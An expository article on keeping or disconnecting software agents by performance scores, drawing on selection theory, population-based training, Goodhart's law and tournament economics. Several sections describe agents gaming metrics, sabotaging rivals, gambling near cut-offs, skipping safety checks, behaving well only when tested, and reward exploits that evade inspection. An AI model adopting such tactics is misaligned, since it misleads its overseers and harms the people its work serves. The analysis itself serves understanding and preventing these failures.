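# Keeping high-performing software agents online and disconnecting poor ones: how selection by performance works and fails

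## What it means to keep or disconnect agents by performance

Performance selection of software agents means running many agents at once, scoring their work, keeping the high scorers online and disconnecting the low scorers. The operator often then replaces the disconnected agents with copies of the high scorers. An agent here is a program that carries out tasks with some autonomy and that someone can start, copy or disconnect as a unit. Many current agents consist of a large language model, which produces text, and a system prompt, which gives standing instructions for the job. Two agents may run on the same model and differ only in their prompts.

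The selector is whoever or whatever determines which agents stay online: an operator with a dashboard, a protocol that removes agents automatically, a market in which agents run out of money, or users who gradually move to the agents they like. Selection relies on a metric, such as tasks closed, income or user approval. The target is the result that selection is meant to produce. The metric measures the target imperfectly, which causes much of the trouble with the practice.

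### The loop

The operator runs a population of agents on comparable work, scores and ranks the agents, disconnects the low scorers and replaces them. The operator then repeats the process.

Suppose a company runs ten customer-service agents and ranks them each week by the number of support tickets they close. Agent A closes 100 tickets but solves the customer's problem in only 60 of them. Agent B closes 80 tickets and solves the problem in 75. A ranks first and B ranks last, so the company disconnects B and replaces it with a copy of A.

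If the copy performs as A did, the company closes 20 more tickets the following week but solves 15 fewer problems. The copy closes 40 tickets without solving the problem, 35 more than B did. The operator has applied the rule correctly and the dashboard shows an improvement, but nobody notices the loss because the company doesn't count solved problems.

### What the loop needs in order to work

Biologists have described the conditions for this kind of process. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ (variation). Different kinds of individuals survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness, which for agents is mostly differential survival). Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). While all three hold, the population evolves. Godfrey-Smith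 (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory, though he offers new formulations. *Evolution and Natural Selection* reproduces a 1985 version of the summary, in which the three conditions are necessary as well as sufficient.

The principles are general enough to cover software. Lewontin requires only the correlation between parent and offspring, whatever the mechanism of inheritance, and he allows that culture could supply it as well as genes. Copying an agent's prompt can therefore count as inheritance, as can copying its weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine its behaviour. He also doesn't require competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. Similarly, a company with enough servers for every agent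 it might want is still selecting among them if it copies some more often than others.

Without copying, the loop can achieve much less. If the operator disconnects the lowest scorer each week and doesn't replace it, the average number of closures per agent rises because the low scores no longer count. But the average can never exceed the score of the best of the original ten agents, which is the only one left after nine weeks. This process has variation and differential survival but no heredity. The geneticist George Price describes it as subset selection in *The Nature of Selection*, written around 1971 and published after his death (Price 1995). This is selection in the ordinary sense, as when someone picks the good apples out of a crate. Darwin's sense differs because offspring are new individuals and may outdo their parents.

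An operator could also fill each gap with a new agent unrelated to the survivors. The population can then keep improving, because good agents keep their places and a newcomer that happens to be good may join them, but each newcomer is no more likely to be good than the original ten were. Minsky (1961) argued in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* that, in any search, a device that can tell which of two attempts is better gives no advantage over trying everything unless new attempts somehow resemble the best earlier ones. Exact copies of A provide that resemblance but reduce variation, so the process stops once A fills all ten places. Copies with small changes maintain all three conditions. One altered copy of A may close 105 tickets, and the next round then starts from that copy.

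The removals must also be related to the trait in question. Price defines selection as a process in which the amounts that carry over are non-randomly related to some property, and he adds that "random selection" is not selection. Experimenters therefore use a neutral control, a comparison run in which they remove and copy agents at random. Any change in that run has a cause other than selection, such as a copying program that tends to make prompts longer.

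### Selection without anyone trying

Selection by performance can improve a population even if no agent tries harder to avoid disconnection, although some agents may. Suppose the ten agents never see their counts, remember nothing from one week to the next and have nothing in their prompts about disconnection. If the operator replaces B with a copy of A, the population still closes more tickets because a better agent has taken B's place, even though no agent has changed its behaviour.

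Learning is change within one agent in response to feedback. If B received its weekly count and began closing tickets sooner, the average would rise with the same ten agents running. Incentives work through foresight. If an agent's instructions say that the lowest scorer goes offline on Friday, it can change its behavior on Monday, before the operator has removed anyone. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ruled out both learning and incentives by giving their agents no payment rule, no feedback and no memory, and their populations still changed.

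This difference affects which remedies work. If an operator hides the metric from the agents, they lose their reason to game it, but selection stays just as strong. Reading the agents' reasoning for signs of a plan may also turn up nothing, because A may close unsolved tickets through an accident in the wording of its prompt. The ranking will spread that accident as readily as a strategy.

The border between these definitions is not sharp. Price reasonably counted trial-and-error learning as a form of selection, since an agent that tries several replies and keeps the one that works is selecting among replies. The difference is whether the change happens inside one agent or in the list of agents that exist. Engineers often want both kinds of change at once.

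### Earlier systems

Computer scientists proposed selecting among the parts of a program well before there were language models. *Pandemonium* (Selfridge, 1959) describes a pattern-recognition machine made of many small components, called demons, that work in parallel. Subdemons compute functions of the data, cognitive demons weigh the results, and a decision demon picks the cognitive demon with the strongest output. Because nobody could know beforehand which functions would be useful, Selfridge proposed starting with a large collection of plausible subdemons and guessed weights, then improving it during use, in part by discarding subdemons of low worth. He thought an assembly of nearly independent modules was easier to modify than a machine in which every part affects every other, and agents are easy to disconnect for the same reason.

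Population-based training applies the full loop to neural networks while they learn. A network ordinarily learns by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to its weights. The outcome depends on settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained dozens of networks side by side with different settings. At intervals, the procedure compares a network's score with the scores of others. It replaces a poor scorer's weights and settings with those of a better network, then alters the copied settings, for instance by multiplying each one by 1.2 or 0.8 at random, and learning resumes. The copy includes everything the better network has learned so far, so networks inherit acquired skill, which does not happen in Mendelian genetics.

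In a toy problem from the same paper, most of the gain from selection came from copying and only a little from random changes. Two workers try to maximise Q = 1.2 − (x² + y²), which peaks at 1.2 when x and y are both zero. Both start at x = y = 0.9, but one can reduce only x and the other only y. Without selection, each worker ends with one number near zero and the other still at 0.9, for a score of 1.2 − 0.81, or about 0.4. With selection, the weaker worker copies the stronger one's position every four steps and makes a small random change to its own direction, and the pair reaches the peak.

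The gains varied on real tasks. On a suite of three-dimensional game levels, Jaderberg and colleagues raised the average score to 106 per cent of human performance, from 93 per cent for a random search over settings that used the same number of networks. In English-to-German translation, they raised a standard quality score to 22.65, from 22.30 for a baseline that engineers had tuned at length by hand. When they applied the method to image generators, they selected on one quality score and reported a related one, a precaution that the company with the ticket dashboard does not take. Selecting on the reported score might have fitted the networks to the test.

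Networks that happened to explore well were copied quickly, and the whole population benefited because the copied weights contained what those networks had found. This benefit of luck does not carry over easily to other settings. An agent that scores well because it had an easy week of tickets gains nothing from that luck that its copies can inherit. The method is also greedy, because it favours whatever is ahead at the moment of comparison. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) gives the learning rate as the example. Good hand-made schedules keep it high for much of the training before lowering it, and population-based training can end with worse networks than such a schedule would produce. The translation result shows that this does not happen every time, but the weakness is general. If poor performers are disconnected every week, an agent that starts slowly will be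 removed even if it would have become excellent later.

### Rules for deciding who goes

The simplest rule is a fixed threshold. For example, an operator might disconnect any agent that closes fewer than 70 tickets a week, which would keep both A and B. Whether an agent stays does not depend on the other agents' scores. Once every agent closes at least 70, selection stops, but in a week with few customers the rule might disconnect all ten.

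When agents are ranked against each other, some agent always comes last, however good they all are. B goes offline with 80 closures and would go offline with 800 if the other nine closed more. Jaderberg and colleagues used a rule of this type, in which each network in the lowest fifth copies one drawn at random from the highest fifth. In a population of ten, that would put the bottom two at risk in each round. They also compared networks in pairs. In a tournament, a network copies a randomly chosen rival if the rival's score is higher. A stricter version requires the rival's lead over the last ten episodes to pass a statistical test, which gives some protection against copying a rival whose lead is due to chance. Bittensor, a live network that removes its lowest earners, also selects by relative standing.

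Under a bankruptcy rule, each agent has a balance that rises with earnings and falls with costs, and an agent is removed if its balance drops below zero. Pilgrim and colleagues simulated a market with this rule. The balance reflects the agent's whole record, so earnings from a good month can cover losses from a bad week. Nobody needs to rank the agents, but a person or a market has to set the prices, and the prices determine what kind of agent survives. If the company paid its agents per closed ticket and charged them for computing time, any extra time B spent solving problems would only lower its balance.

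The last common rule keeps every agent online, but a router sends more customers to agents with high scores and fewer to the rest. Price built his general definition of selection around cases like this one. He described someone pouring a lot from flasks of strong solution and a little from flasks of weak solution, which makes the mixture stronger although every flask contributed. Suppose agents A and B split the tickets equally and close all they receive. A solves 60 per cent and B about 94 per cent, so about 77 per cent of customers get a solution. If the router gives A three quarters of the tickets, the figure drops to about 68 per cent, with both agents still online. The router also needs to score rates rather than totals. Otherwise, an agent with more traffic will close more tickets for that reason alone and then receive even more traffic. Even with rates, an agent that gets little traffic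 produces little evidence, so an unlucky early score may take a long time to correct.

### How the loop can fail

A's rise is a case of gaming because the metric goes up in a way that does not serve the target, whether or not A aims to do this. A good agent can also be disconnected because it happened to draw the hardest tickets in the week it was evaluated. Traits that nobody measures can change too, because they vary with the measured one. In Price's example, a prospector who picks samples by their visible gold also changes the amount of unseen silver in the bag.

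An agent can harm the others, for instance by passing them its difficult tickets to raise its own rank. Lewontin reports a similar conflict in a mould, where a mutant particle displaces the normal one inside the cell, although cells with only the mutant die. Survival can also come to depend on pleasing or deceiving the judge, meaning the person, program or agent that assigns the scores. Variety can also run out. If all ten of the company's agents descend from A, the company will have no B left to copy when it starts to count solved problems. Jaderberg and colleagues found more erratic and sometimes poorer results in populations of ten or fewer.

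## What the mathematics of selection predicts

### The Price equation

When an operator removes some agents and copies others, the average of a trait can change for two reasons. Agents with more of the trait may leave more copies, and the copies may differ from the agents they came from. *Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970) derives an equation that separates the two effects.

Number the agents from 1 to N. Agent i has a trait value zᵢ, such as the tickets it closes in a week, and it leaves wᵢ successors in the next round. An agent that stays online counts as its own successor, so w is 0 for an agent that the operator disconnects, 1 for one that it keeps, and 2 for one that it keeps and copies once. Let dᵢ be the average difference between agent i's successors and agent i itself, and let a bar stand for an average over the old population. The new mean is the sum of wᵢ(zᵢ + dᵢ) divided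 by the number of successors, Nw̄, which equals

(mean of wz)/w̄ + (mean of wd)/w̄.

The covariance of w and z is the mean of wz minus w̄z̄. Substituting this and subtracting the old mean z̄ gives the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + (mean of wd)/w̄.

The first term is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, which is an agent's number of successors divided by the average number. It is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to leave more successors. The second term is the average change in the trait during copying, with each agent weighted by its number of successors.

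In the company with ten agents, w differs from its average of 1 only for A, which has two successors, and B, which has none, so the other eight agents' scores don't affect the covariance. The covariance with tickets closed is (100 − 80)/10 = 2, and the covariance with problems solved is (60 − 75)/10 = −1.5. Multiplying these by ten gives the 20 extra closures and the 15 lost solutions. If the copying program rewords A's prompt and the copy closes only 95 tickets, the second term is −0.5 and the mean rises by 1.5 instead of 2. In a neutral control the first term is zero on average, so a steady trend must come from the second term.

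Price pointed out that the equation applies outside genetics. If students with higher IQs are more likely to pass a course, and nobody's IQ changes much during it, the covariance term gives the difference in mean IQ between those who enter and those who finish. He thought the covariance form was no help in numerical work but very useful for reasoning. One can imagine a plot of the number of successors against any trait and ask whether a straight line fitted to the points would slope. An operator can draw that plot for every trait it logs, including those the ranking ignores.

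The equation is exact for the round that has just ended, but it can't forecast the next round unless we know that round's covariance. The covariance changes as the population does, and it is zero once A fills all ten places.

### Traits that change together

The lost solutions in the example are a correlated response, a change in a trait that varies together with the selected one. Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold (1983) gave the standard formula in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*. For two traits it reads

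Δz̄₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz̄₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂.

Each β is a selection gradient, the rate at which relative fitness rises with one trait while the other stays constant. G₁₁ and G₂₂ are the variances of the inherited parts of the two traits, and G₁₂ is the covariance between those parts. If the operator ignores the second trait, β₂ is zero, but that trait still changes by G₁₂β₁.

Suppose closures per week and the percentage of tickets solved are normally distributed across a large population, with standard deviations of 10 and 6 and a correlation of −0.5, and that copies inherit both traits completely. The covariance is −0.5 × 10 × 6 = −30. Keeping the top fifth of agents by closures and filling the other places with their copies raises mean closures by 1.4 standard deviations, or 14 per week. The gradient β₁ is 14/100 = 0.14, so the mean percentage solved changes by −30 × 0.14 = −4.2 percentage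 points.

According to the same equations, the operator can prevent that fall by rewarding the percentage solved with a gradient of 4.2/36, or about 0.117. If the pressure on closures stays the same, mean closures then rise by 10.5 instead of 14, so the operator gives up a quarter of the apparent gain.

Pilgrim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between their agents' accuracy and token use (tokens are the pieces of text that providers charge for), so a market that charged only for tokens also selected against accuracy. They chose two traits with a known link, but an operator may not know which traits are linked, and the calculation covers only the traits the operator has measured. The covariances can also change as selection proceeds, so a forecast for the next round is more reliable than one for the next fifty.

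### Shares of a population and habits of one agent

If a population contains a few distinct types of agent, it is often easier to follow their shares than the mean of a trait. The replicator equation does this in continuous time. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) gives it as

ẋᵢ = xᵢ[(Px)ᵢ − xᵀPx].

Here xᵢ is the share of type i, ẋᵢ is its rate of change, and P is the table of payoffs each type receives against each other type. The term (Px)ᵢ is type i's average payoff in the current population, and xᵀPx is the average across the whole population. A type's share therefore grows if its payoff is above average and shrinks if it is below. This equation is the Price equation's covariance term for the trait "belongs to type i", with perfect copying.

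Selection can lower a population's average performance when each agent's results depend on which other agents are present. Suppose agents work in pairs, and some agents, called passers, hand their hard tickets to their partner. Two ordinary agents close 80 tickets each. When an ordinary agent is paired with a passer, the ordinary agent closes 60 and the passer closes 100. Two passers close 70 each. If passers make up a tenth of the population, they average 97 closures against 78 for the others, so they spread. They also do better at every other mixture, so they keep spreading until all the agents are passers and the average has fallen from nearly 80 to 70. Poultry breeders faced a similar problem with caged hens and selected whole groups instead of individuals.

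The replicator equation also describes a simple kind of learning, in which the shares represent one agent's probabilities of choosing different actions. In Cross learning, as described in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020), an agent chooses an action and receives a reward r between 0 and 1. The agent then raises the probability of that action from π to π + r(1 − π) and multiplies the probability of every other action by 1 − r.

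An agent chooses action i with probability πᵢ. When it does, that probability rises by rᵢ(1 − πᵢ). When it chooses another action j, the probability of i falls by rⱼπᵢ. Weighting each change by how often it happens and adding them up gives an expected change of πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where r̄ is the agent's average reward. This has the same form as the replicator equation. For example, if an agent gives short and long replies equally often, with rewards of 0.8 and 0.4, the probability of short replies rises on average by 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6), or 0.1.

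Each update is a random jump, so the match holds only on average. Börgers and Sarin (1997) proved in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* that a learning model of this kind converges to the replicator dynamics in a continuous-time limit, as each step becomes very small. Training one agent on closures and removing agents based on closures therefore push towards the same behaviour, and a flaw in the metric will affect both.

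The equivalence is weaker away from the limit. With large steps, a run of luck can push a probability to 0 or 1, and Cross learning then never changes it, just as a type that has disappeared from a population can't return by copying. Adding exploration, which makes an agent keep trying actions that currently look worse, can change which outcomes are stable. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) reports this effect from earlier work on another learning rule.

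### How much of a high score is luck

So far the scores have been exact. Now suppose an agent's score is M = V + E, where V is its true quality and E is an error. Let V and E be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. M then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41.

An operator keeps the top 20 per cent of agents by score, M. The top fifth of a normal distribution averages 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, and the standard deviation of M is about 1.41, so the survivors' average score is about 1.98. Quality, V, contributes half of the variance of M, so an agent's expected quality is half its score. The survivors' average quality is therefore about 0.99, and the other half of their apparent advantage is luck.

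If E is fresh luck each month, the survivors will average about 0.99 in their next evaluation, even though none of them has become worse. An operator who doesn't expect this may blame the agents for the drop, or may credit some change it made when the agents it almost removed score higher. In the Price equation with M as the trait, the covariance term is 1.98 and the second term is −0.99, because neither the survivors nor their copies keep the luck.

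The effect depends on the size of the error:

| Standard deviation of the error | Survivors' average score | Survivors' average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.57 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.98 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 3.13 | 0.63 |

Surviving agents score highest where the operator has selected them least accurately. Even so, selection with an error of 1 achieves about 70 per cent of the gain that perfect measurement would, which may be acceptable if evaluations are expensive. But with the same error, about 43 per cent of the agents whose true quality is in the top fifth score below the top fifth and go offline.

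### How much evidence a removal needs

An operator can reduce this kind of error by giving each agent more tasks, but the number it needs may be surprisingly large. Suppose one agent succeeds in 80 per cent of tasks and another in 75 per cent. The operator wants a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, so that it would wrongly declare a difference between two equal agents only one time in twenty. It also wants 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the real difference. The usual approximation for the number of tasks per agent is

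n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25)/0.05² ≈ 1,090.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. The middle bracket adds the variances of a single success or failure for the two agents. At 100 tickets a week, each agent would need about eleven weeks. The required number of tasks varies with the inverse square of the difference in success rates, so about 80 tasks are enough to distinguish 80 per cent from 60, but distinguishing 80 from 79 requires more than 25,000.

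After only 100 tasks each, the worse agent has about a one in five chance of being ahead. Ranking makes this problem worse because the operator looks at the extremes. If ten identical agents all succeed 80 per cent of the time, then after 100 tasks the best will typically have succeeded on about 86 per cent and the worst on about 74. An operator who disconnects the lowest-ranked agent every week will therefore always find one that seems to perform poorly, even when all the agents are equally good.

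These numbers apply when tasks are independent and equally hard for both agents. If the operator gives both agents the same tasks, differences in difficulty cancel out and it may need fewer tasks. The operator may reasonably accept weaker evidence when a mistake would do little harm, for example because it keeps the removed agent's prompt and can restart the agent.

### Spending a limited testing budget

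Testing every agent 1,090 times wastes most of the effort on agents that are nowhere near the best. Successive halving shifts that effort to the stronger agents. The operator divides the testing budget equally among rounds, and in each round tests all remaining agents equally and discards the worse half, until one remains. Karnin and colleagues introduced the method in 2013, and Jamieson and Talwalkar analysed it in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015).

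With 16 agents and 6,400 test tasks, there are four rounds of 1,600 tasks. Each of the 16 agents receives 100 tasks in the first round, each of the best eight receives 200 in the second, each of the best four 400 in the third, and each of the last two 800 in the fourth. The two finalists complete 1,500 tasks each, whereas an equal division would give every agent 400. The early rounds can still eliminate the best agent. If it succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the other fifteen 75 per cent, it has roughly a one in eight chance of being eliminated in the first round.

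The procedure also needs only about two evaluations per agent, however large the budget is. This saves money if checking the results costs more than producing them, for example when people have to check whether a customer's problem was solved. When Jamieson and Talwalkar used the method to tune machine-learning models, it typically reached comparable accuracy about ten times faster than baseline methods.

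The original analysis assumes that each agent's results vary around a fixed average. Jamieson and Talwalkar instead let an agent's measured performance change during testing, as a network's does while it trains, provided that it eventually settles. Two agents can be compared safely before they settle, once each agent's distance from its own final value is no more than half the final gap between the two. But the operator doesn't know how fast the agents settle, so it can never confirm that the winner is the best. Like population-based training, the method can remove an agent too early if it improves slowly at first.

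Both versions assume that an agent's results don't depend on the operator's choices, which Jamieson and Talwalkar call an oblivious adversary. An agent violates this assumption if it performs well only when it detects a test, or if its score depends on which other agents are still online. Most companies also have a broader aim than the method, which is designed to find the single best agent without regard to how well customers are served during the search. By the end, it has reduced sixteen agents to one.

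### Errors that more testing does not remove

Some errors are permanent, such as A's habit of closing unsolved tickets, which its copies inherit. If E is an error of this kind, the survivors in the earlier calculation will score 1.98 again next month, and so will their copies, so the operator won't see the fall in scores that might have warned it. Using more tasks would make M more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to V.

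When errors are normally distributed, stricter selection still helps. Keeping the top 1 per cent instead of the top 20 per cent raises average true quality from 0.99 to 1.88. Stricter selection may not help if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential function. Very large errors are then rare, but much more common than under a normal distribution.

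*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses a selector that keeps everything above a threshold and raises the threshold without limit. It assumes that quality V and E are independent, that V has a finite mean, and that E's tail is sufficiently heavier than V's and meets a condition slightly stronger than being heavy. The survivors' average V then approaches the average of the whole population, so agents with enormous scores are on average no better than agents picked at random. If E's tail is instead light enough, as a normal tail is, and V has no upper bound, the survivors' average V rises without limit.

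The reason is that quality does little to help an agent pass a high threshold when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t falls as 1/t³. An agent one unit better than average is only 0.3 per cent more likely than an average agent to exceed a threshold of 1,000. If errors are normal and the threshold is 5, the better agent is about 110 times as likely to exceed it.

A simpler case shows the same mechanism at realistic thresholds, although its errors are not strictly heavy-tailed. Errors are still normally distributed, but one agent in a hundred has a prompt that happens to add 10 points to its score, perhaps because the agent closes and reopens the same ticket many times. If the operator keeps the top 20 per cent of agents, only 5 per cent of those kept have the faulty prompt, and average quality is still about 0.96. If the operator keeps the top 1 per cent,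 almost all of them have the faulty prompt, and average quality is about zero.

Independence between error and quality is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think it fails in practice. In their example, quality V is normally distributed, agents with V between −1 and 1 have normal errors with variance 4, and all other agents have no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet nearly all the agents that pass a very high threshold are mediocre ones with erratic scores. Kwa and colleagues put the survivors' limiting quality at 0. It seems to be 1, because agents at the upper edge of the erratic group need the least luck, but either way quality does not keep rising with the threshold. An agent that foresees a cut may have a reason to make its own results erratic by gambling.

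Kwa and colleagues mainly study the training of language models with a reward model, a program that rates text in place of a person. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, because a model can collect a huge reward on rare occasions while behaving almost exactly as before. For example, an exploit that earns 1,000 points in one task out of a hundred adds 10 points per task on average, but someone who inspects 20 random tasks has an 82 per cent chance of not seeing it.

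It is unclear how common such errors are. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open-source reward models and found mostly light tails, with one ambiguous result. But earlier researchers had found that training too hard against a reward model lowers true quality, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are related in those models. An operator can remove extreme scores by capping the metric, for instance by counting at most 120 closures a week. This works badly where extremes matter. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss.

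### Goodhart's law and the ticket count

The usual wording of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the metric further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They proved that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between metric and goal.

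*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) classifies the ways the relationship between a metric and its goal breaks down. In its starting model, a regulator applies a fixed threshold to the metric.

In the regressional variant, selecting for a metric also selects for the difference between the metric and the goal. The calculation with V and E is an example, and so is A, whose closures exceed its solutions by far more than B's do. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest variant to correct, by using Bayes' rule to discount high scores. However, if an operator has tested every agent equally, the discount changes the operator's expectations but not the ranking. Discounting affects which agents stay online mainly when some scores rest on much less evidence than others.

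The extremal variant appears when selection moves agents into a range where the old relationship between score and quality of work no longer holds. For example, agents that close 90 tickets a week might solve more problems than agents that close 60 because they are better at the job. But if no agent can read and answer 150 tickets a week, an agent that closes that many must be closing some unread. A company that studied its agents before it began selecting them would have seen only the range in which closing more tickets meant solving more problems. *Embedded Agency* compares this to extrapolation, and considers it harder to anticipate than the regressional variant because behaviour can change abruptly.

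Both of these need only selection, whereas causal Goodhart requires the regulator to intervene. If the company sets its software to close every ticket after a day without a reply, the count rises but no more problems are solved. A useful intervention can also make the metric less reliable. If knowledge of the product helps agents both to close tickets and to solve problems, giving every agent the complete manual benefits customers, but knowledge no longer varies between agents. The remaining differences in closures may come largely from haste, so the count becomes a worse basis for choosing which agents to remove next.

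Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goal. A vendor paid for each agent online may notice that the company ranks agents by closures, and supply agents that split every request into two tickets. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a "cobra effect" when the regulator's own incentive causes the problem, after a story about people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. The equivalent here is an agent that learns that closures keep it online and starts opening tickets to close them.

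## What agents do when they can foresee disconnection

An agent can respond to the prospect of disconnection only if it knows something about the rule, has some control over its score and tends to act in ways that keep it online. That tendency could come from its prompt, from training on similar scores or from earlier rounds of selection, and it doesn't require a wish to survive. Economists have studied the same problem in employees and fund managers, whose pay and jobs depend on results. Their models assume that people calculate well and pursue their own advantage, so the predictions hold for software only to the extent that it behaves the same way.

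### Effort moves to what the operator measures

Most jobs have several parts, and some are much easier to measure than others. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this problem with an employer who rewards a worker who divides effort among several tasks.

Suppose a customer-service agent can spend each minute of computing time either closing tickets or checking that its answers work, and a minute of either uses the same resources. If only closing tickets helps it stay online, any minute spent checking would help it more if spent closing tickets. The agent therefore stops checking altogether, even if the reward for closing tickets is small. It shifts only part of its time away from checking if checking also helps it stay online, for instance because customers reopen tickets that it didn't solve.

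Holmstrom and Milgrom used their model to explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers who respond strongly to incentive pay. A worker on a fixed wage who doesn't mind a moderate amount of work gains nothing by neglecting one task for another, so the employer can ask for the split it wants. Many language-model agents also do what their prompts ask without any threat of disconnection. If an operator starts ranking them by how many tickets they close, they may stop doing the checks they used to do when asked. The operator could avoid this by ranking only the agents that close tickets and having other, unranked agents check the answers.

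### Harming a rival

Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen (1981) gave the standard model of competition by rank in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*. Two workers each produce an output that depends on effort and luck. The employer pays a prize W₁ to the one who produces more and a smaller prize W₂ to the other. When the two are evenly matched, each raises effort e until

(W₁ − W₂) g(0) = C′(e).

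Here C′(e) is the cost of a little more effort, and g(0) is the rate at which extra effort raises the chance of winning. For software agents, the gap between the prizes is the value of staying online. If the difference in luck between two agents has a standard deviation of 10 tickets, closing one more ticket raises an agent's chance of ranking first from 50 to about 54 per cent. If the standard deviation is 40, the chance rises only to about 51 per cent, so the employer needs a wider gap between the prizes to get the same effort.

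Ranking protects agents against bad luck they share, because a week with few customers lowers both scores without changing their order. But rank depends on the difference between the scores, so one closure fewer for the rival helps an agent as much as one more of its own. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, Lazear (1989) added sabotage to the model, so that a wider gap between the prizes encourages both effort and sabotage. If two agents each prevent five of the other's closures, their chances stay even and the company loses ten closures. Lazear concluded that employers may do better with smaller differences in pay where workers can easily harm one another.

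An agent that finds the fix for a common fault can harm its rivals just by leaving the fix out of the notes that all the agents share. The number of rivals it has to harm depends on the rule for disconnection. If the operator disconnects only the lowest of ten agents, an agent in danger needs just one rival to finish below it, but if the operator keeps only the best, the agent has to finish above all nine. If the operator instead keeps every agent that meets a fixed threshold, an agent gains nothing by harming its rivals.

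### Gambling near a cut-off

A fixed threshold can make an agent prefer a worse method if that method's results vary more. Suppose the operator disconnects every agent that scores below 75. An agent can use a safe method that scores 70 every time or a risky one that scores 90 or 30 with equal probability. The safe method has the higher average, 70 against 60, but an agent that uses it will always be disconnected at review, while an agent that uses the risky method has a one in two chance of staying online.

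If a hundred agents are in this position and all of them gamble, about 50 will survive with scores of 90. The survivors will look strong to the operator, although the hundred averaged 60 and would have averaged 70 without the rule. If the survivors keep using the risky method, they will average 60 at the next review, and only about three of the original hundred will get through five reviews.

A fixed cutoff gives agents that average below it a reason to gamble and agents that average above it a reason to be cautious. Suppose the cutoff is 75 and scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. An agent that averages 70 passes about 16 per cent of the time, and one that averages 80 passes about 84 per cent of the time. If both double their standard deviation to 10, the weaker agent's chance rises to 31 per cent and the stronger agent's falls to 69 per cent. The weaker agent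 would gain from the change even if it lowered its average to 68, because it would pass about 24 per cent of the time, up from 16.

The operator can weaken this incentive by judging an agent on its average over several reviews. With five independent reviews, an agent using the risky method needs four or five good results to average at least 75. The chance of this is about 19 per cent, which is still higher than the safe agent's chance of zero.

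### Risks that rarely appear in the record

An agent can also gamble in a way that looks like steady good work. Suppose that, at each review, skipping a slow safety check gains it 1 point with probability 0.99 and loses it 200 points with probability 0.01. The average result is 0.99 − 2.00 = −1.01 points per review, but the chance of avoiding the loss through 20 reviews is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. Most agents that skip the check will therefore have 20 points, while a careful agent that always earns half a point per review will have 10.

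Disconnecting an agent after its first loss does not prevent the damage from that loss. If a hundred agents skip the check and each goes offline as soon as it causes a loss, the 82 or so that remain will have earned about 1,640 points between them, but all hundred together will have a net loss of about 1,840. Copying the top scorers makes this worse, because the risky group grows despite the removals if the copies enlarge it by more than about 1 per cent per review.

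An operator would need about 300 reviews of one agent to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one loss. The operator could find the problem much sooner by examining the agent's work as well as its score, to see whether it skips the safety check.

### Why pay contracts can't screen out imitators

Investors face this problem with hedge funds, private investment funds that often disclose their results but not how they achieved them. A typical manager receives 2 per cent of the fund each year plus 20 per cent of any return above a benchmark. Foster and Young (2010) proved in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* that unskilled managers can capture a sizable part of the fees meant for skilled ones, and that no pay contract can separate the two groups using only their past returns.

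Foster and Young set out the method in an earlier working paper, *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007). Suppose a skilled manager beats the benchmark by 10 per cent every year, and an unskilled manager with a $100 million fund wants to match this. The unskilled manager sells options, contracts that pay the buyer if some event occurs, such as a fall in share prices below a set level. The manager picks an event for which options sell at 1/11 of a dollar per dollar of payout, and sells enough of them to owe $110 million if it occurs. The sale raises $10 million, so the fund holds $110 million, just enough to cover the payout.

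If the event doesn't occur, the fund has beaten the benchmark by 10 per cent. If it does occur, the fund is empty. Foster and Young show that the manager can choose the options so that the fund survives with probability of at least 10/11. To copy excess growth by factors x₁, x₂ and so on up to x_T, the chance of success is at least

1/(x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T).

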